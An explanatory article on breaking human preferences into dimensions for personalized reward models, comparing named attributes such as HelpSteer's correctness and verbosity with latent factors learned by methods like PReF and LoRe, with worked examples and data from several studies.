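# Named attributes and learned factors as ways to break down human preferences

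## What does it mean to break a preference into dimensions?

A large language model writes text in response to a prompt, and the companies that build chatbots adjust such models so that people like the responses better. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare responses, and developers train a second model, called the reward model, to predict those comparisons. The reward model gives each response to a prompt a score that predicts how much people will like it. Developers then train the chatbot to write responses that score highly.

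Most reward models give each response a single score that applies to everybody. A newer family of models scores each response on several dimensions and gives each person their own weights for those dimensions. Some of these models use dimensions chosen and named beforehand, such as correctness or verbosity. Others learn unnamed dimensions from people's choices.

### From choices to numbers

Raters, the people whose choices between responses serve as data, usually see two responses to the same prompt and pick one instead of scoring each. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, describe a public website that uses this format because a consistent grading scheme is hard to set across many people. Later votes from the site support that choice, since raters' standards changed while their rankings held steady. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting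 Pickier*, tracked 1.26 million votes on pairs of models that never changed. For the same pair, the share of votes calling both answers bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, but among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024.

The Bradley–Terry model connects such choices to rewards. It says that the chance of preferring response A to response B is the logistic function of the difference in their rewards:

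P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If A and B have equal rewards, the predicted chance that a rater picks A is 50%. If A leads by 1, the chance is 73%, and if it leads by 3, the chance is 95%. To fit a reward model, developers start with the choices raters made and adjust the model to make those choices as probable as possible under this rule. Only differences between rewards affect the predictions, so adding ten to every reward changes none of them, and a reward of 4.6 means nothing by itself. The rule also allows for wavering, since someone with a 73% preference for A will still pick B about one time in four.

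A reward model scores a response using an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model produces to represent the prompt and response. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) uses embeddings with 4,096 entries in its experiments. The simplest reward model multiplies each entry by a fitted coefficient and adds up the results. The coefficients define a direction in this 4,096-dimensional space, and responses whose embeddings lie further along that direction score higher.

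### Why one reward is not enough

*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a subjective question where 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% prefer the other. A system that cannot distinguish between people can always give the majority's answer, which leaves 49% of people unhappy every time, or it can mix the two answers, which leaves everyone unhappy about half the time.

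The reward model also cannot distinguish indifference from a population split down the middle. Under Bradley–Terry, a 51–49 split corresponds to a reward gap of 0.04, and two answers that nobody can tell apart would get almost the same gap. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) give an everyday example in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*: one user likes formal answers, another likes casual ones, and a shared reward rates the two styles about equally and satisfies neither user. Some of these splits have nothing to do with quality. Gârbacea (2026) points out in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that one reader of a technical explanation wants a short definition and another wants a long account with examples, and that both preferences are reasonable.

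A separate reward model for each person would fix this in principle. In practice it would typically take thousands of data points per user, according to Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, and hardly anyone will sit through that. The compromise is to share most of the model and leave only a few numbers to the individual:

r_u(x, y) = w_u · φ(x, y)

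Here x is the prompt, y the response and u the person. φ(x, y) is a short list of scores for that response, one per dimension, and it is the same for everybody. The shared set of dimensions is called the basis. The weights in w_u measure how much, and in which direction, that person cares about each dimension. The dot means to multiply each score by its weight and add the results. Three groups proposed this form at about the same time in early 2025: Barreto and colleagues, Shenfeld and colleagues, and Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*. With a basis of eight dimensions, a size that Eldagla and colleagues use, a new user needs only eight fitted numbers, whereas a full direction in the embedding space would need 4,096.

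The formula assumes that a response has the same score on a dimension for everyone, although people may differ in how much they care about that dimension. It also assumes that more of a dimension is always better or always worse for a given person. A single verbosity dimension therefore can't represent someone who prefers answers of middling length. The basis would need another dimension, such as distance from a middling length. Some designs drop the weighted sum, and Shenfeld and colleagues describe one that gives each person an ideal point and ranks responses by how close they come to it. The weighted sum is much easier to fit and interpret, though, and it works with both named and learned dimensions.

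### Two users and two answers

A basis might have two dimensions, correctness and verbosity, each scored from 0 to 4 as in *HelpSteer2* (2024). Suppose somebody asks how vaccines work and gets two answers. Answer A is complete and rather long, while Answer B is short and skips a step. Ana gives correctness a weight of 1.0 and verbosity a weight of 0.2, because she mildly enjoys detail. Ben gives correctness a weight of 0.5 and verbosity a weight of −0.8, because he dislikes long answers.

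| | Correctness | Verbosity | Ana's reward | Ben's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 4 | 3 | 4.6 | −0.4 |
| Answer B | 3 | 1 | 3.2 | 0.7 |

For Ana, A scores 1.4 higher than B, so under the Bradley–Terry rule she has an 80% chance of choosing A. For Ben, A scores 1.1 lower than B, so he has a 25% chance of choosing A.

The breakdown shows where Ana and Ben disagree. A scores one point higher than B on correctness and two points higher on verbosity. For Ana, A leads by 1.4, with 1.0 from correctness and 0.4 from verbosity. For Ben, A trails by 1.1, because it gains 0.5 from correctness but loses 1.6 from verbosity. Both want a correct answer, and they disagree only about length. A single reward model fitted to votes from equal numbers of people like Ana and people like Ben would predict that 53% choose A, with a reward gap of 0.10, and nobody could recover the disagreement about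 length from those numbers.

Only the differences between the two answers entered the sums. If A and B had been equally long, Ana and Ben would have agreed, and no number of such votes would have revealed Ben's distaste for length. The same problem arises in collecting real data. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person who tells a chatbot about struggling with a loss. Some people want a reply that affirms their faith and others want a secular one, but if the language model only produces secular replies, raters cannot show which they prefer. The researchers found that on everyday prompts, sets of four answers sampled in the ordinary way included one leaning towards traditional values only 15% of the time, averaged across models. When they asked a model to write four answers together that represent diverse values,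 the figure rose to 60%.

### Where the dimensions come from

A named attribute is a dimension that somebody defines in words before fitting. Its scores come from human or AI labels. For instance, the annotator guidelines in *HelpSteer* (2023) describe a correct response as one that is factual and covers everything the instruction requires, and a response low in verbosity as one that gets to the point without extra wording. Ana and Ben's basis consists of named attributes.

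A latent factor is a dimension learned from preference data without being defined in advance. The fitting procedure takes records of who chose what and finds scores and weights that together predict those choices. Bose and colleagues defend this approach by arguing that preferences are often subjective and hard to articulate, so a list drawn up beforehand may miss what people care about. Barreto and colleagues similarly point out that raters only have to rank pairs of responses, not explain their choices. One basis can also combine learned and handcrafted dimensions, and Barreto and colleagues suggest adding handcrafted ones for agreed measures such as safety or factuality.

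Ana's weights multiply the scores in φ, and the Bradley–Terry rule turns the result into a probability, whether φ came from a rating guide or from a fit to thousands of choices.

### Span, axes and names

People who discuss these models often conflate the rewards a basis can express, the axes that describe those rewards, and the names of the axes.

The span of a basis is the set of all reward functions that can be made by weighting its dimensions. Imagine a third user, Chloe, who cares only about whether an answer is formal. Her taste lies outside the span of correctness and verbosity, so no weights on those two dimensions can reproduce it. At best, the model will use an accidental link between formality and length. Every finite basis has this limit. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), which studies robots that learn from people, treats any finite set of features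 as a truncation of the infinite set needed to span all rewards.

Rules about the weights can further limit which preferences a model can represent. LoRe, the method of Bose and colleagues, requires nonnegative weights that add up to one. Ben's weight of −0.8 breaks that rule, so LoRe could represent him only if the basis also had a dimension for brevity. Eldagla and colleagues measured the effect of this rule on artificial users who had been assigned tastes that were often opposite. With one dimension, LoRe correctly predicted 51% of held-out choices, which is about chance, while a model that allowed negative weights predicted 89%. With two dimensions, LoRe also reached 89%.

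Many different sets of axes can describe the same span. If we score the two vaccine answers on correctness plus verbosity and on correctness minus verbosity, and change Ana's weights to 0.6 and 0.4, her rewards are still 4.6 and 3.2. We can convert the weights for Ben and everyone else in the same way, so we couldn't tell from the predictions which pair of axes was used. Named attributes avoid this problem because their definitions fix the axes before fitting. Latent factors have no such definitions, and Shenfeld and colleagues note that the split into scores and weights is not unique.

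Naming an axis makes a claim about what it measures, and that claim can be wrong. Lee and colleagues describe their learned dimensions as preference styles, "e.g., conciseness or formality", but their training procedure starts those dimensions from random values and doesn't tie any of them to either word. Named attributes carry a different risk, because scores labeled "correctness" might track how confident an answer sounds. A basis can therefore have a wide span even if nobody can name its axes, and clear names don't prevent it from leaving out most of what people argue about.

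### The data and the grounds of comparison

Most of the evidence on real people comes from three collections.

- **PRISM.** Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models, many of them about values or controversial subjects, and rated up to four opening responses on a slider recorded as 1 to 100. Each rating carries a pseudonymous identifier that links to a profile of the rater, including how important that person considers named attributes such as factuality and creativity.
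- **Community Alignment.** This dataset from Zhang and colleagues holds 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, who picked their favourite from sets of four responses. For 2,582 prompts at least ten people judged the same responses, and the median rater supplied 67 comparisons, against 19 in PRISM.
- **Chatbot Arena.** Visitors write any prompt they like, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad"; by 2025 the site had collected over 3 million votes, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). The public log that Chen and colleagues used covers 1.8 million votes up to August 2024 and has a scrambled identifier for each voter, but it contains no prompts or answers, so nobody can compute embeddings from it.

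Named attributes and latent factors can be compared on four grounds. Two of these are interpretability and uniqueness of the axes. A dimension is interpretable if a person can correctly describe what it rewards. The axes are unique if the data and method determine a single set of dimensions, so that a second fit couldn't return a different set that predicts equally well.

Coverage is how much of people's disagreement a basis can express, and it depends heavily on the measure. A common one is held-out accuracy, the share of choices not used in fitting that the model predicts correctly. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, argue that the room for improvement is limited at the bottom by the accuracy of a single reward model for everyone and at the top by how consistent each person is. Across Ana and Ben, a single model that always predicts A for the vaccine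 question is right 53% of the time. Knowing their weights perfectly raises that only to 78%, because each of them sometimes picks the answer they usually like less. A low score on real data may therefore mean a poor basis, inconsistent raters, or people who mostly agree.

Ease of auditing is how readily an outsider can find out what the model rewards, and for whom. If Ben's profile lists −0.8 for "verbosity", an auditor can test that score by showing him a long answer and a short one that are equally correct and asking which he prefers. If the −0.8 were for "factor 2", the auditor would first have to work out what factor 2 measures.

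## How is a reward model with named attributes built, and what do its scores measure?

To build a reward model on named attributes, developers define each attribute, collect labels under those definitions, train a model to predict the labels, and choose weights that turn the predictions into one reward. The chip company NVIDIA documented each of these steps for its HelpSteer datasets, released in 2023 and 2024. Other systems have since used longer lists of attributes, weights that change with the prompt, and machine-generated labels.

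### Five attributes on written scales

NVIDIA chose the attributes in *HelpSteer* to match faults it had noticed in a chatbot trained on volunteers' ratings. The chatbot's answers were sometimes inaccurate, incoherent, oversimplified or too long, so raters scored correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, as well as overall helpfulness. NVIDIA did not design the list to cover what people disagree about.

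Each attribute has a scale from 0 to 4, with a written description of every step. A complexity of 0 means that a child could understand the wording, while 4 means that an expert in the field could have written it. Verbosity depends on what the prompt calls for, so two answers of the same length can get different scores. Under the guidelines in *HelpSteer2*, a bare "yes" to a yes-or-no question is succinct, and a "yes" that restates the question and explains itself is verbose.

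For the 2023 dataset, about 200 raters in the United States scored 37,120 responses, with one rater per response. For the 2024 dataset, NVIDIA used about 1,000 raters and had at least three of them score each of 21,362 responses. The second dataset produced a far better reward model. On RewardBench, a test of 2,985 pairs in which one response is known to be better, the same base model picked the better response 66.1% of the time after training on the first dataset and 88.8% after training on the second. The improvement can't be attributed entirely to the labeling, because the 2024 responses also came from stronger and more varied language models.

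### From five ratings to one reward

A linear layer on top of the language model turns each embedding into five numbers, one per attribute, so each attribute has its own direction in the embedding space. During training, NVIDIA minimized the squared gap between predictions and ratings, averaged over the five attributes and all responses:

loss = average of (predicted rating − actual rating)²

This loss does not use comparisons between responses, so a predicted correctness of 3 means what the rating guide defines it to mean, that the response is mostly accurate with a little missing. A Bradley–Terry reward has no such fixed meaning.

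NVIDIA combined the five predictions into a single reward using a weighted sum, and searched for the weights that did best on RewardBench. We can apply the published weights for its 70-billion-parameter model to an example from the rating guide. The prompt gives a paragraph about a pop song and asks whether the paragraph contains any religious comments, yes or no. One response is "No", and the other is a full sentence saying there are none.

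| | Weight | Rating of "No" | Adds | Rating of full sentence | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.65 | 4 | 2.60 | 3 | 1.95 |
| Correctness | 0.80 | 4 | 3.20 | 4 | 3.20 |
| Coherence | 0.45 | 4 | 1.80 | 4 | 1.80 |
| Complexity | 0.55 | 0 | 0.00 | 1 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | −0.40 | 0 | 0.00 | 2 | −0.80 |
| **Reward** | | | **7.60** | | **6.70** |

"No" scores 0.90 higher. It gains 0.65 from helpfulness and 0.80 from brevity, and loses 0.55 on complexity. We can't use the Bradley–Terry rule to convert this difference into a probability, because NVIDIA fitted the scores to ratings rather than choices.

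Long answers can earn a higher reward despite the weight of −0.40 on verbosity, because they are often complex too, and complexity has a positive weight. Another example in the rating guide, a list of some twenty eczema treatments, scores 4 on both attributes. It gains 2.20 from complexity and loses 1.60 to verbosity, so the two together raise its reward by 0.60. An auditor has to look at the attributes jointly to know how the model scores long answers.

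The weights also depend on the model and the use. For NVIDIA's larger model, with 340 billion parameters, the weight on verbosity was −0.33 and the weight on helpfulness was 0.3, less than half the figure above. When NVIDIA used the smaller reward model to train chatbots, it kept the weights on helpfulness, correctness and coherence and dropped the other two, so the chatbots trained without any explicit penalty on verbosity.

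These weights are the ones that best reproduce a benchmark's answers, and they are the same for everyone. The design would also allow personal weights. For example, a developer could keep the five predictions and fit five new weights to the choices of Ben, who dislikes long answers.

### Weights that change with the prompt

Safety matters a great deal when somebody asks about explosives but hardly at all when they ask for help with algebra, so one set of weights doesn't suit every prompt. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduces a model called ArmoRM, whose weights depend on the prompt.

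ArmoRM has 19 attributes, which the researchers gathered from eight existing datasets. Five are the HelpSteer attributes. Another five, including truthfulness and honesty, come from UltraFeedback, a dataset that GPT-4 labeled. Five concern computer code, one concerns safety, and three are overall quality scores. The researchers rescaled all the ratings from 0 to 1. They then took an existing single-score reward model with 8 billion parameters, froze it, and fitted a linear layer that predicts the 19 ratings from its embeddings. Each response had ratings for only some attributes, so they left the missing ratings out of the fit.

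A small network called the gate sets the 19 weights using only the embedding of the prompt. The weights are never negative and add up to one. The researchers trained the gate on pairs of responses from ten preference datasets, using the Bradley–Terry rule. Because scores run from 0 to 1, differences between responses are tiny, so the model multiplies them by a fitted constant before applying the rule. The constant starts at 100. At that value, a response that scores 0.02 higher than the other has an 88% chance of being preferred.

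Nonnegative weights created a problem. Most of the 19 scores rose with verbosity, so any mixture of them would favor long answers, and the gate had no negative weight with which to push back. The researchers therefore subtracted some verbosity from every score:

corrected score = original score − λ × verbosity score

Each attribute has its own λ, chosen so that the corrected score has zero correlation with verbosity across the responses in UltraFeedback. Suppose a long answer scores 0.80 on helpfulness and 0.70 on verbosity, and a short one scores 0.74 and 0.40. With λ at 0.4, the long answer's helpfulness falls to 0.52 and the short one's to 0.58, so the short answer now scores higher.

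The correction is crude because it works only on average over one dataset, and it also removes credit for helpfulness when an answer is long because it contains more useful material. If we apply the formula to the verbosity score itself, λ has to be 1 and nothing is left of the score. The final reward then can't represent the preference of someone like Ana, who mildly enjoys detail. Debiasing a reward model for everybody can therefore remove a dimension on which people really differ.

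ArmoRM did well for its size, scoring 89.0 on a version of RewardBench where the single-score model it was built on scored 83.6 and NVIDIA's 340-billion-parameter model scored 89.3. It is unclear how much of the gain came from the attributes, because the gate also learned from a great deal of preference data and the researchers didn't test fixed weights on the same 19 scores. The gate learned from pooled choices, so its weights reflect what people in general want in response to a kind of prompt, and two people who type the same prompt get the same weights.

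Researchers have since used ArmoRM to simulate human raters. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) mixed pairs of its 19 outputs to represent raters with different tastes, then measured the trained chatbots on five outputs, three of which were not used in training. Such raters can differ only in how they weight ArmoRM's outputs, so tests that rely on them can't reveal tastes that those outputs don't cover.

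### Back to one score, and on to rubrics

NVIDIA soon found that the five attributes did not improve accuracy. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) trained one model to predict all five attributes and another to predict only helpfulness, using the same responses. The helpfulness model scored slightly higher on RewardBench, at 93.0 compared with 92.4. The researchers noted that developers using the simpler model also don't have to choose how to weight the attributes.

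They also collected direct comparisons for the same pairs of responses. Even when two responses had the same helpfulness rating, raters consistently preferred one of them 45.5% of the time. The best model in the study was trained first on the helpfulness ratings and then on the comparisons, and it scored 94.1 on RewardBench. It outputs a single number, which ranged from −33.5 to 2.7 on that benchmark. NVIDIA gained a point or two of accuracy with this model but lost the separate attribute scores that had made the reward easier to interpret.

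More recently, developers have turned to rubrics, which are lists of criteria written for one prompt. A rubric for the question about how vaccines work might include "explains immune memory" and "says why some vaccines need boosters." A judge, usually another language model, decides which criteria the answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. Each criterion is more specific than "correctness" and easier to check.

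However, rubrics are hard to combine with personal weights. The formula for personal rewards needs dimensions that recur across prompts, so that a model can learn Ben's weight on verbosity from some questions and use it on others. His opinion of the booster criterion doesn't help predict which response he would prefer when he asks for a poem or help with a tax return. A developer could add a few standing criteria, such as length and tone, to every rubric, but these would be a short list of named attributes again.

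### Does a score measure what its name says?

Even in the rating guides, an attribute can cover more than its name suggests. One example in *HelpSteer* asks for a two-sentence summary of a passage about blue light. A response that just copies the passage's first sentence gets 1 out of 4 for correctness, although the sentence is true. Raters had to count missing information against correctness, so the score measures both truth and completeness. A user who raised the weight on "correctness" to reduce false statements would also get fuller answers.

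The attributes also overlap. NVIDIA published each attribute's correlation with helpfulness, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect positive one.

| Correlation with helpfulness | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |

In HelpSteer2, the helpfulness and correctness ratings nearly duplicate each other. If we plot one against the other, about 97% of the spread lies along a single line. This may be because wrong answers are unhelpful, or because raters form one overall impression and score both attributes accordingly. The correlation is stronger than in the first dataset, which *HelpSteer2* attributes to better responses. Its explanation is that nearly all of them were coherent (3.64 out of 4 on average), so correctness became the main difference between good and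 bad ones. Whatever the cause, the five named attributes are not five independent dimensions, and this kind of overlap also makes fitted weights unstable.

Verbosity looks much more separate, with a correlation of only 0.06. NVIDIA argued that training a model to predict verbosity would help it distinguish length from quality. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *RM-Bench* on Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, NVIDIA's 340-billion-parameter model. They had GPT-4o produce correct and incorrect responses to the same prompts, each in a concise and a detailed version, and plotted the model's correctness score against its verbosity score. If each score measured only the attribute it is named after, the four kinds of response would fall into four separate corners of the plot.

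They did so only for safety prompts, where one response refuses a harmful request and the other complies. In mathematics and code, the scores of correct and incorrect responses overlapped heavily. Liu and colleagues concluded that the model has difficulty separating correctness from other factors. A simpler reading is that it often failed to identify the right answer. For code, an obvious reason is that NVIDIA's raters had no programming expertise, so the company filtered out prompts containing code, and the raters skipped any that required it. Under either reading, there is little reason to trust a "correctness" score for a computer program.

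The attributes may still have helped. When the wrong answer was longer or better formatted than the right one, Nemotron picked the right one 56.1% of the time. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a single-score model with a slightly higher average across the whole test, did so 46.6% of the time, which is worse than guessing. But Nemotron is more than forty times larger, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from the attributes. Both models date from 2024, and current language models are far better at mathematics and code.

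Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, studied the embeddings inside reward models instead of their outputs. They froze each model and trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a label such as "correct" or "incorrect" from the embedding. They tested six dimensions: the five HelpSteer attributes and harmlessness. No model ranked high on all six. The strongest 8-billion-parameter model reached 91% on harmlessness but only 70 to 73% on helpfulness, correctness and coherence.

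The results on the HelpSteer attributes are weak evidence about what reward models represent. Two unrelated models, UltraRM-13B and RM-Gemma-2B, have the same six accuracies to within 0.1 points, although in a different order. Probes that learned nothing and always gave the more common label would produce this kind of match. If that is what happened, this baseline is about 74% on correctness and 91% on complexity, and most of the models in the table did no better. The harmlessness results hold up, since accuracies there ranged from 54.5% to 91%. Even a successful probe shows only that the information is in the embedding, and the reward may not depend on it.

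*reward-lens* (2026) traced how the preference for one response over another builds up across a model's 32 layers. In a single-score model from the Skywork series, the gap between the two responses reached half its final size about 90% of the way through, whichever attribute the pair was meant to test. In ArmoRM, this halfway point came earlier on average and varied much more from pair to pair. *reward-lens* interprets this as a sign of the prompt-dependent gate. But the final gaps in ArmoRM were only 0.02 to 0.10, so small fluctuations in early layers could also produce some of the irregularity. The 19 names describe ArmoRM's outputs, and the computation behind them is no more orderly than in the single-score model.

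### Learning an attribute from rewritten text

Formal comments tend to be polite and long, so a model trained on formality ratings of natural text may learn politeness or length instead. *PrefPalette* (Li, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) replaced such ratings with text that a language model rewrote for this purpose.

The researchers started with Reddit comments. A large model, Llama 3 405B, rewrote each comment at several levels of one attribute, with instructions to preserve the meaning and everything else about the style. This produced pairs such as a more formal and a less formal version of the same comment. Nobody has to label the pairs, because the researchers already know which version they asked to be more formal. They then trained a small 1-billion-parameter model to score the more formal version higher, using the Bradley–Terry rule with "more formal" in place of "preferred". They did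 this for each of 19 attributes. Nine concern style and manners, such as sarcasm and empathy, and ten are basic human values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as tradition and security.

A further model combines the text with the outputs of the 19 small predictors to predict which of two comments a Reddit community would vote up. It gives each attribute a weight that depends on the comment and the setting, and averaging these weights over a community's comments gives a profile of that community. Verbosity carries weight in AskHistorians, sarcasm in MaliciousCompliance, and empathy in support groups. Across 45 communities, PrefPalette's average accuracy was 46.6% higher than GPT-4o's, but the comparison favors PrefPalette because it was trained on Reddit votes, while GPT-4o worked from a prompt.

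PrefPalette comes closer than HelpSteer or ArmoRM to modeling disagreement, because its weights differ between groups of people. It also draws on values, which a list made from chatbot faults would never include. But its profiles are harder to interpret than they look:

- The weights are always positive and add up to one, so they show how much an attribute matters to a community and not whether the community likes it.
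- The combining model receives each small predictor's internal embedding, not its score. An embedding from the formality predictor can carry information about topic or length as well, and all of it counts as "formality" in the profile.
- During training, the researchers gradually withheld the attributes so that the finished model could run without them. That saves computing, but a model running this way has no attribute weights for anyone to inspect.

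How well the rewriting isolates an attribute depends on the model that does it. Llama was supposed to change sarcasm without changing politeness, and it is doubtful that anyone could do this consistently. Li and colleagues checked the profiles with human evaluators and found that highly weighted attributes correlated with what communities preferred, while attributes with low weights hardly did. This supports the profiles as a rough guide to what communities care about, but it can't show that each predictor measures only the attribute it is named after.

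### What human and AI labels cost

AI labels are much cheaper than human labels, and so more plentiful. ArmoRM drew on 240,000 AI-labeled examples from UltraFeedback and 35,000 human-labeled examples from HelpSteer. NVIDIA avoided GPT-4 labels for HelpSteer because nobody had established their biases or checked them against human judgment, and because OpenAI's terms forbade using the output to build competing models.

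Some of those biases are measurable. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues found that human raters preferred the second response they saw in 41.6% of cases and the first in 36.5%, though some of that gap may reflect better responses in second place. They cite a 2023 study that put position bias between 25% and 75% for GPT-4 and Claude as judges. They also compared their best model with a Skywork model whose training data probably included GPT-4's judgments. The two scored within 2.2 points of each other on test questions with human answers, but the Skywork model led by 11 to 19 points on questions where GPT-4 had supplied the answers, apparently because it had learned GPT-4's preferences.

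A label like "helpfulness" is incomplete until we know who gave the ratings. ArmoRM sensibly has separate attributes for helpfulness ratings from human raters and from GPT-4, because the judges and instructions differed.

A few attributes can be computed, so nobody has to judge them. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, added four computed features to ordinary reward models: response length, whether the response is a refusal, a toxicity score, and similarity to the prompt. On a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, results rose from below 0.74 to as high as 0.84. Length is the only one of these attributes whose name is beyond dispute, although it differs from NVIDIA's verbosity attribute, which depends on the prompt. Toxicity scores usually come from another trained model, so the same doubts apply to them.

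Getting consistent human labels can mean discarding many of them. In the first round for HelpSteer2, agreement between raters was 0.47 for helpfulness and 0.17 for coherence, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. NVIDIA clarified its instructions, kept the three most similar ratings of each response, removed raters who often disagreed with others, and dropped about 10% of the samples because their helpfulness ratings still differed too much. In all, it discarded about half of the annotations. Agreement rose to 0.79 for helpfulness but only 0.43 for coherence.

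Filtering out disagreement makes sense if an attribute is a property of the response and disagreement about it is error. The formula for personal rewards makes the same assumption. But NVIDIA's researchers acknowledged that some of the disagreement could come from individual preferences rather than mistakes. The raters also all lived in the United States and worked in English. If one person finds a response clear and another finds it muddled, the filter removes that difference before any personal weights could capture it.

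## How is a basis learned from people's choices?

To learn a basis, developers have to estimate the shared scores and personal weights together, using only a record of who chose what.

### A table with most of its entries missing

We can arrange people's choices in a table with one row per rater and one column per pair of responses. An entry is 1 if the rater picked the first response and 0 if they picked the second. Most entries are blank because each rater judges only a small fraction of the pairs. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, the choices depend on a second, unobserved table, which contains each rater's reward gap between the two responses in each pair. We can fill in part of this second table for Ana and Ben, the two users from the vaccine example.

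| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| Ben | −1.1 | 1.0 | −0.1 |
| Dev | −0.5 | 1.5 | ? |

In Pair 1, the vaccine question, the first answer leads by one point on correctness and two on verbosity. In Pair 2 it leads by two points on correctness and ties on verbosity. In Pair 3 it leads by three points on correctness and two on verbosity. These leads are the sums of those in the first two pairs, so the third column has to be the sum of the first two, whatever weights a person has. Dev, a new rater, never saw Pair 3 but must have a gap of 1.0 on it and a 73% chance of picking the first answer.

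This works because the table has rank two, meaning that two weights per rater determine every entry, however many rows and columns we add. Learning a basis assumes that the real table of reward gaps has low rank, or nearly so. With 1,000 raters and 10,000 pairs, the table has ten million entries, but eight dimensions would describe it with 88,000 numbers.

The idea comes from recommendation systems. In *Learning from Comparisons and Choices*, Negahban, Oh and colleagues (2017) point out that without a restriction such as low rank, each person's preferences are unrelated to anyone else's and have to be learned separately. They think it reasonable that choices between products depend on a handful of factors, such as quality, price and aesthetics, even if nobody knows which factors matter. Low rank also covers a population made up of distinct types. If there are five types of customer, five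 dimensions are enough, and each customer has a weight of one on their own type's dimension and zero on the rest.

Park, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Preference Completion*, worked out how much the assumption of shared dimensions reduces the data needed. If there are as many items as users, the number of comparisons needed per user grows roughly with the number of dimensions. Without sharing, it grows with the number of items. Finding the best table of a given rank is computationally intractable in general, so they wrote the table as a product of user vectors and item vectors. Their algorithm holds the item vectors fixed while it solves a small separate problem for each user's vector, then holds the user vectors fixed while it updates the items, and repeats.

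Unlike a shop with a fixed catalogue, a chatbot can produce a new response every time. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models work with), there are about 10^45 possible texts of just ten tokens. Bose and colleagues make this point to explain why we can't learn a separate vector for each item. The methods below instead learn a function φ that turns the embedding of any prompt and response into scores, even if the response has no column in the table.

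### PReF starts with a rough factorization

Shenfeld and colleagues' method, PReF (Personalization via Reward Factorization), fits scores and weights by making the observed choices as probable as possible (maximum likelihood). The model multiplies these two unknowns together, so training corrects each in proportion to the current value of the other, and bad starting values for either spoil both. Different random starts can produce quite different models, some with user weights that carry no information.

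PReF deals with this by computing a starting point from the table of choices:

1. Apply a singular value decomposition (SVD) to the table. An SVD rewrites a table as a sum of patterns, from the largest to the smallest. Each pattern consists of one number per rater and one number per pair, and multiplying them gives that pattern's contribution to each entry. PReF keeps the largest few patterns, one for each dimension of the basis.
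2. Use the rater numbers as initial weights and the pair numbers as initial scores, dividing the size of each pattern equally between them.
3. Train a neural network to reproduce the pair scores from the text, by minimizing the squared error. The network can then score text that is not in the table.
4. Adjust the network and the weights together by maximum likelihood, with a penalty on the sum of the squared weights.

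The starting point is only approximate because the SVD works on choices, not reward gaps. Even if it reproduced the table perfectly, a choice recorded as 1 would become a reward gap of 1, which the Bradley–Terry rule converts to a probability of 73%, and a choice recorded as 0 would become a gap of 0, or 50%. The last step has to correct these errors.

Shenfeld and colleagues added the penalty because either the weights or the scores tended to become very large. Doubling all the scores and halving all the weights changes no prediction, so the choices alone can't determine the scale, and scale is not the only thing they leave open. To choose the number of dimensions, Shenfeld and colleagues suggest looking for the point where the sizes of the patterns stop falling steeply. They used eight dimensions for their artificial raters and six for a dataset based on PRISM.

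For a new user, PReF freezes the network and fits only that person's weights. This is logistic regression, a standard problem with a single best solution, so the result no longer depends on the starting point.

PReF also selects the questions. If Ben has only compared responses of equal length, the next question should compare a long response with a short one. The method keeps track of the directions that earlier questions have tested, then generates two responses at opposite ends of the direction where its estimate of the person's preferences is least certain. A choice gives more information when it was hard to predict. If p is the predicted chance that the person picks the first response, the information gained is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and 0.09 at 90%. In a study with volunteers, Shenfeld and colleagues used 15 such questions per person.

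### LoRe and the reward-feature model

LoRe, the method of Bose and colleagues, leaves out the SVD and fits scores and weights directly to the choices. For each comparison, the loss is

log(1 + e^−gap)

where the gap is the rater's reward for the chosen response minus their reward for the rejected one. The loss is close to zero when the model strongly favors the response that the rater chose. LoRe averages it over each rater's comparisons before adding up the raters, so someone who made ten comparisons counts as much as someone who made two hundred.

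The experiments use a simple φ. The researchers froze an existing reward model, took its embeddings, which have 4,096 entries, and learned one direction in the embedding space for each dimension of the basis. With eight dimensions, the model learns 32,768 numbers shared by all raters, plus eight for each rater. The researchers also describe versions that put a small neural network on top of the embeddings or retrain part of the language model. Freezing the reward model saves a lot of computing. However, that model learned from pooled choices, and if its embeddings don't record some feature of a response, no LoRe dimension can reward that feature.

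LoRe represents each person as a blend of the basis rewards, say 70% of one and 30% of another, because its weights are nonnegative and add up to one. For a new user, it keeps the basis fixed and fits the blend to a few of their choices.

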